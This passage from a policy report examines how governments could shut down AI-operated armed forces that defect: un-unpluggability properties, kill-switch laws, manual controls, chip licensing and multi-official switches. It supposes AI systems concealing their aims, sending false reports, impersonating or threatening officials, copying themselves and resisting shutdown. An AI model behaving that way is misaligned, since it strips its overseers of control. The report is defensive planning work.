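2. More resilient infrastructure, including secure communications and backup systems.
3. A detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots.

Four discussions cannot show which responses would work, and in the scenario they considered, the armed forces still obeyed. After a defection, the government would at least know which army the machines belonged to. But it might still think a foreign power had hacked them, and send its remaining loyal units to the border when its real opponent was already inside the country. A false report from the defecting AIs could encourage that mistake.

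### What makes an AI system hard to unplug

Even after officials agree on the cause, they may be unable to switch the system off, or too many people may object to doing so. Some writers on AI risk call this "un-unpluggability" and divide it into six properties.

| Property | How it hinders a shutdown | When an AI-operated force would acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system gains power before people can react | Possibly only during the crisis |
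| Concealment | People don't see its strength or its aims | Before the crisis, if it plans to defect |
| Redundancy | No single failure stops it | Before, because engineers design it that way |
| Dependence | Switching it off harms people who rely on it | Before, through ordinary use |
| Defences | It can resist or retaliate | Before, because the state arms it |
| Copying and growth | It spreads faster than people can remove it | Partly before, as the army buys more machines |

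An AI-operated force gets its weapons from the defence ministry, whereas a civilian AI would have to steal or build them and might be detected while trying. Militaries also normally require redundancy, since an army that stopped working when it lost one data centre would be useless against a human enemy. Most of what makes defected forces hard to switch off could therefore be in place before any AI system misbehaved.

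Growing dependence on AI probably meets the least opposition, because each step is useful. The Pentagon already describes the US military as becoming an "AI-first fighting force", according to DW. The longer an army relies on AI, the more people have a reason to oppose a shutdown, including the soldiers whom the machines protect and the companies that sell the machines. Civilian users would object too. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for it.

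Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares shutting down an AI with the OpenAI board's attempt to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal authority, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Altman was not an armed opponent, but the case still shows that formal power to stop something may fail when many people have a stake in its continuing.

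### Legal power to order a shutdown

A government would normally need no new law to order its own forces to stand down. The legal gaps concern the private companies that supply those forces with computing, software and electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control in the United States tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. The Texas disconnection law would not help in a rebellion because it applies only when the grid is under stress.

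Declaring an emergency would not necessarily help. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that under the National Emergencies Act a president must name the existing laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it sooner. President Trump declared one for the electricity grid in August 2026, but *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) describes an order aimed at foreign-made equipment.

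Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might ignore these obstacles in a national catastrophe. The law matters more in the first days, when people have the most options but the evidence is weak and a power company's lawyers may tell it to wait.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to restrict or shut down its system. The grounds would include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill had support from both parties, but it was still a proposal in October.

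The 26 deaths in the RAND exercise would exceed the bill's threshold, but officials would first have to establish that an AI system had acted against its developer's or operator's intentions. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI they offer to others, so it apparently would not apply to models that an army ran for itself. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds that even the question of who should decide is unsettled, as are what the switch would turn off and when using it would be justified.

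Britain has gone no further. Members of the House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers in September, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’*. The government refused within days, saying it "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. The government's reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. That objection is weaker for an army whose bases and vehicles are in the country. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of power to halt AI deployment among ten gaps in British policy, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

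Passing such a law does little harm, but using it could do a great deal, and a government could use it for the wrong reasons. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). It summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* describes a separate attempt by the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic, which a federal judge found was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. It also notes that a legal switch is only "a declaration" without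 the technical means to carry it out.

For armed forces, purchasing contracts may matter more than new laws. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government should keep the authority and technical ability to stop any AI that a mission depends on, restore an earlier version, and carry on without the vendor. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Pentagon to certify AI weapons before it awards a contract. A record of how each system tends to fail would also make unusual behaviour easier to recognise.

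### Human crews and manual controls

A human-crewed reserve would keep trained people, simple weapons, fuel and field telephones separate from the automated force. A reserve of 20,000 people would cost $3 billion a year, assuming $150,000 per person and no major new equipment. That is about 6 percent of the $54 billion requested for American autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027. No large military appears to have created a reserve for this purpose, though most still have many human-crewed units by default.

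The main objection to these reserve units is that they would look increasingly wasteful as machines became better at fighting. A finance ministry would see an expensive force that loses exercises, and drones might destroy much of it in a real war. But the reserve's most useful job might be to hold a few control rooms, communications sites and ammunition stores long enough to disconnect the AI forces, which wouldn't require it to win a war alone. It would also need officers authorised to act if they lost contact with the capital, so people could also use it to stage a coup.

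Manual controls on the grid have already proved useful. After hackers cut power to Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers drove to substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. In 2019 the US Congress ordered a pilot programme to study ways of isolating important grid equipment, including with non-digital devices, but most utilities have kept automating.

Staffing is the main cost. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, so the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks would need 990. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $100 million a year, a small fraction of what the data centres cost. One objection is that a saboteur could use the same switch, and another is that one person at a remote site is easy to threaten or shoot. At a site with its own gas plant, the staff would also need to be able to shut off the gas supply.

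Weapons could have manual controls too, such as a plug that a person has to insert before a drone's warhead will arm. If each plug took two minutes, arming 10,000 drones a day would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. This would be cheap, and Ukrainian crews already prepare many of their explosives by hand. But a plug wouldn't control a gun that stays armed between shots, and robots able to repair a drone could probably insert one. Commanders under attack would also be tempted to remove anything that slowed them down.

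### Building data centres away from cities

Moving AI facilities away from cities would reduce the number of people an attack on them might kill. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so placing a site 500 kilometres away would add roughly five thousandths of a second to each question and answer. That delay would matter for steering a weapon in its last moments but hardly at all for planning a mission. The need for new power lines, water supplies and staff housing would be a larger drawback.

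No country seems to require this separation for the sake of a future shutdown. Developers mainly look for land and electricity, which sometimes takes them to remote places anyway. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, and the Air Force offered land on several bases.

A remote, guarded data centre with its own power plant would be safer to attack but harder to reach, and would closely resemble the AI headquarters described earlier. Police, utility workers and ordinary soldiers can more easily enter one near a town. The best site might be far from homes, on a separate grid connection and close to a human-crewed garrison. Choosing sites this way would help only with new facilities, since nobody is likely to move a working data centre that cost billions of dollars.

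### Chips that need a renewed licence

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a related 2024 proposal to give each chip a digital certificate that a regulator would renew periodically. Slashdot explains that the chip would stop or slow down if its certificate expired. People could then disable a data centre without reaching the building, by refusing to renew its chips' certificates.

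The length of the licence would determine how long the AI side could last once renewals stopped. Suppose the largest existing site used 30-day licences that expired evenly through the month. Twenty-seven days after the last renewal, a tenth of the chips would still work, enough for 147 copies of the 80-terabyte model from earlier examples. One-day licences would all expire within a day, but any fault that stopped renewals for longer than that would also switch off chips in hospitals and banks.

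Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. No government appears to require such licences for AI chips in general. The circuit would probably add little to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Persuading foreign buyers to accept an American off-switch would be much harder than paying for the circuit, and the proposal depends on countries agreeing to put the mechanism in all advanced chips.

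Licensing new chips would also fail to constrain a force that had kept a few thousand older ones, since chips last for years and that many could run a few copies of the same model. Armies would want exemptions, because a chip that stopped working when it lost contact with a regulator would be a serious weakness in an ordinary war.

### Who should hold the switch

Any remote shutdown mechanism could stop loyal machines as well as defected ones. In a partial defection, defecting AI systems that captured the mechanism could disarm the rest of the army in minutes. An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a similar objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that the bill would create new weaknesses throughout the country's digital infrastructure. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the government a way to read private messages. A researcher soon found a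 flaw in the chip.

Requiring several people to agree reduces this risk but makes the switch harder to use. The table assumes a 10 percent chance that the AI side can deceive, threaten or impersonate any one official, and a 20 percent chance that each official is unreachable in the crisis.

| Officials who must agree | Chance that the AI side can use the switch | Chance that people can't |
|---|---|---|
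| The only one | 10% | 20% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The calculation that makes three of five look like a sensible compromise depends on the officials being independent. If they all used the same phone network, one intruder could cut off or impersonate all of them. They would need to meet in person or have several separate ways to confirm an order. A switch that could disconnect a machine but not send it new instructions would do less damage in the wrong hands.

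### Warning other nuclear powers

Every group in the RAND exercise wanted international cooperation that included China, and participants suggested setting up a private channel in advance. Such a channel would be especially valuable to a government that was considering using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or could no longer trust its own missile warning systems. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A similar agreement could cover the loss of control over AI-operated forces and provide code words, kept on paper, so that each side would know it was talking to a human.

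Governments have taken some steps in this direction. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). No public agreement appears to cover what nuclear powers should do if one of them loses control of its army.

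The cost would be trivial. The main objection is that a government would have to admit to a rival that its army had stopped obeying, just when it was least able to defend itself. RAND's participants worried about this too, and wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage. The rival might also refuse the call, as China's defence minister refused one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.
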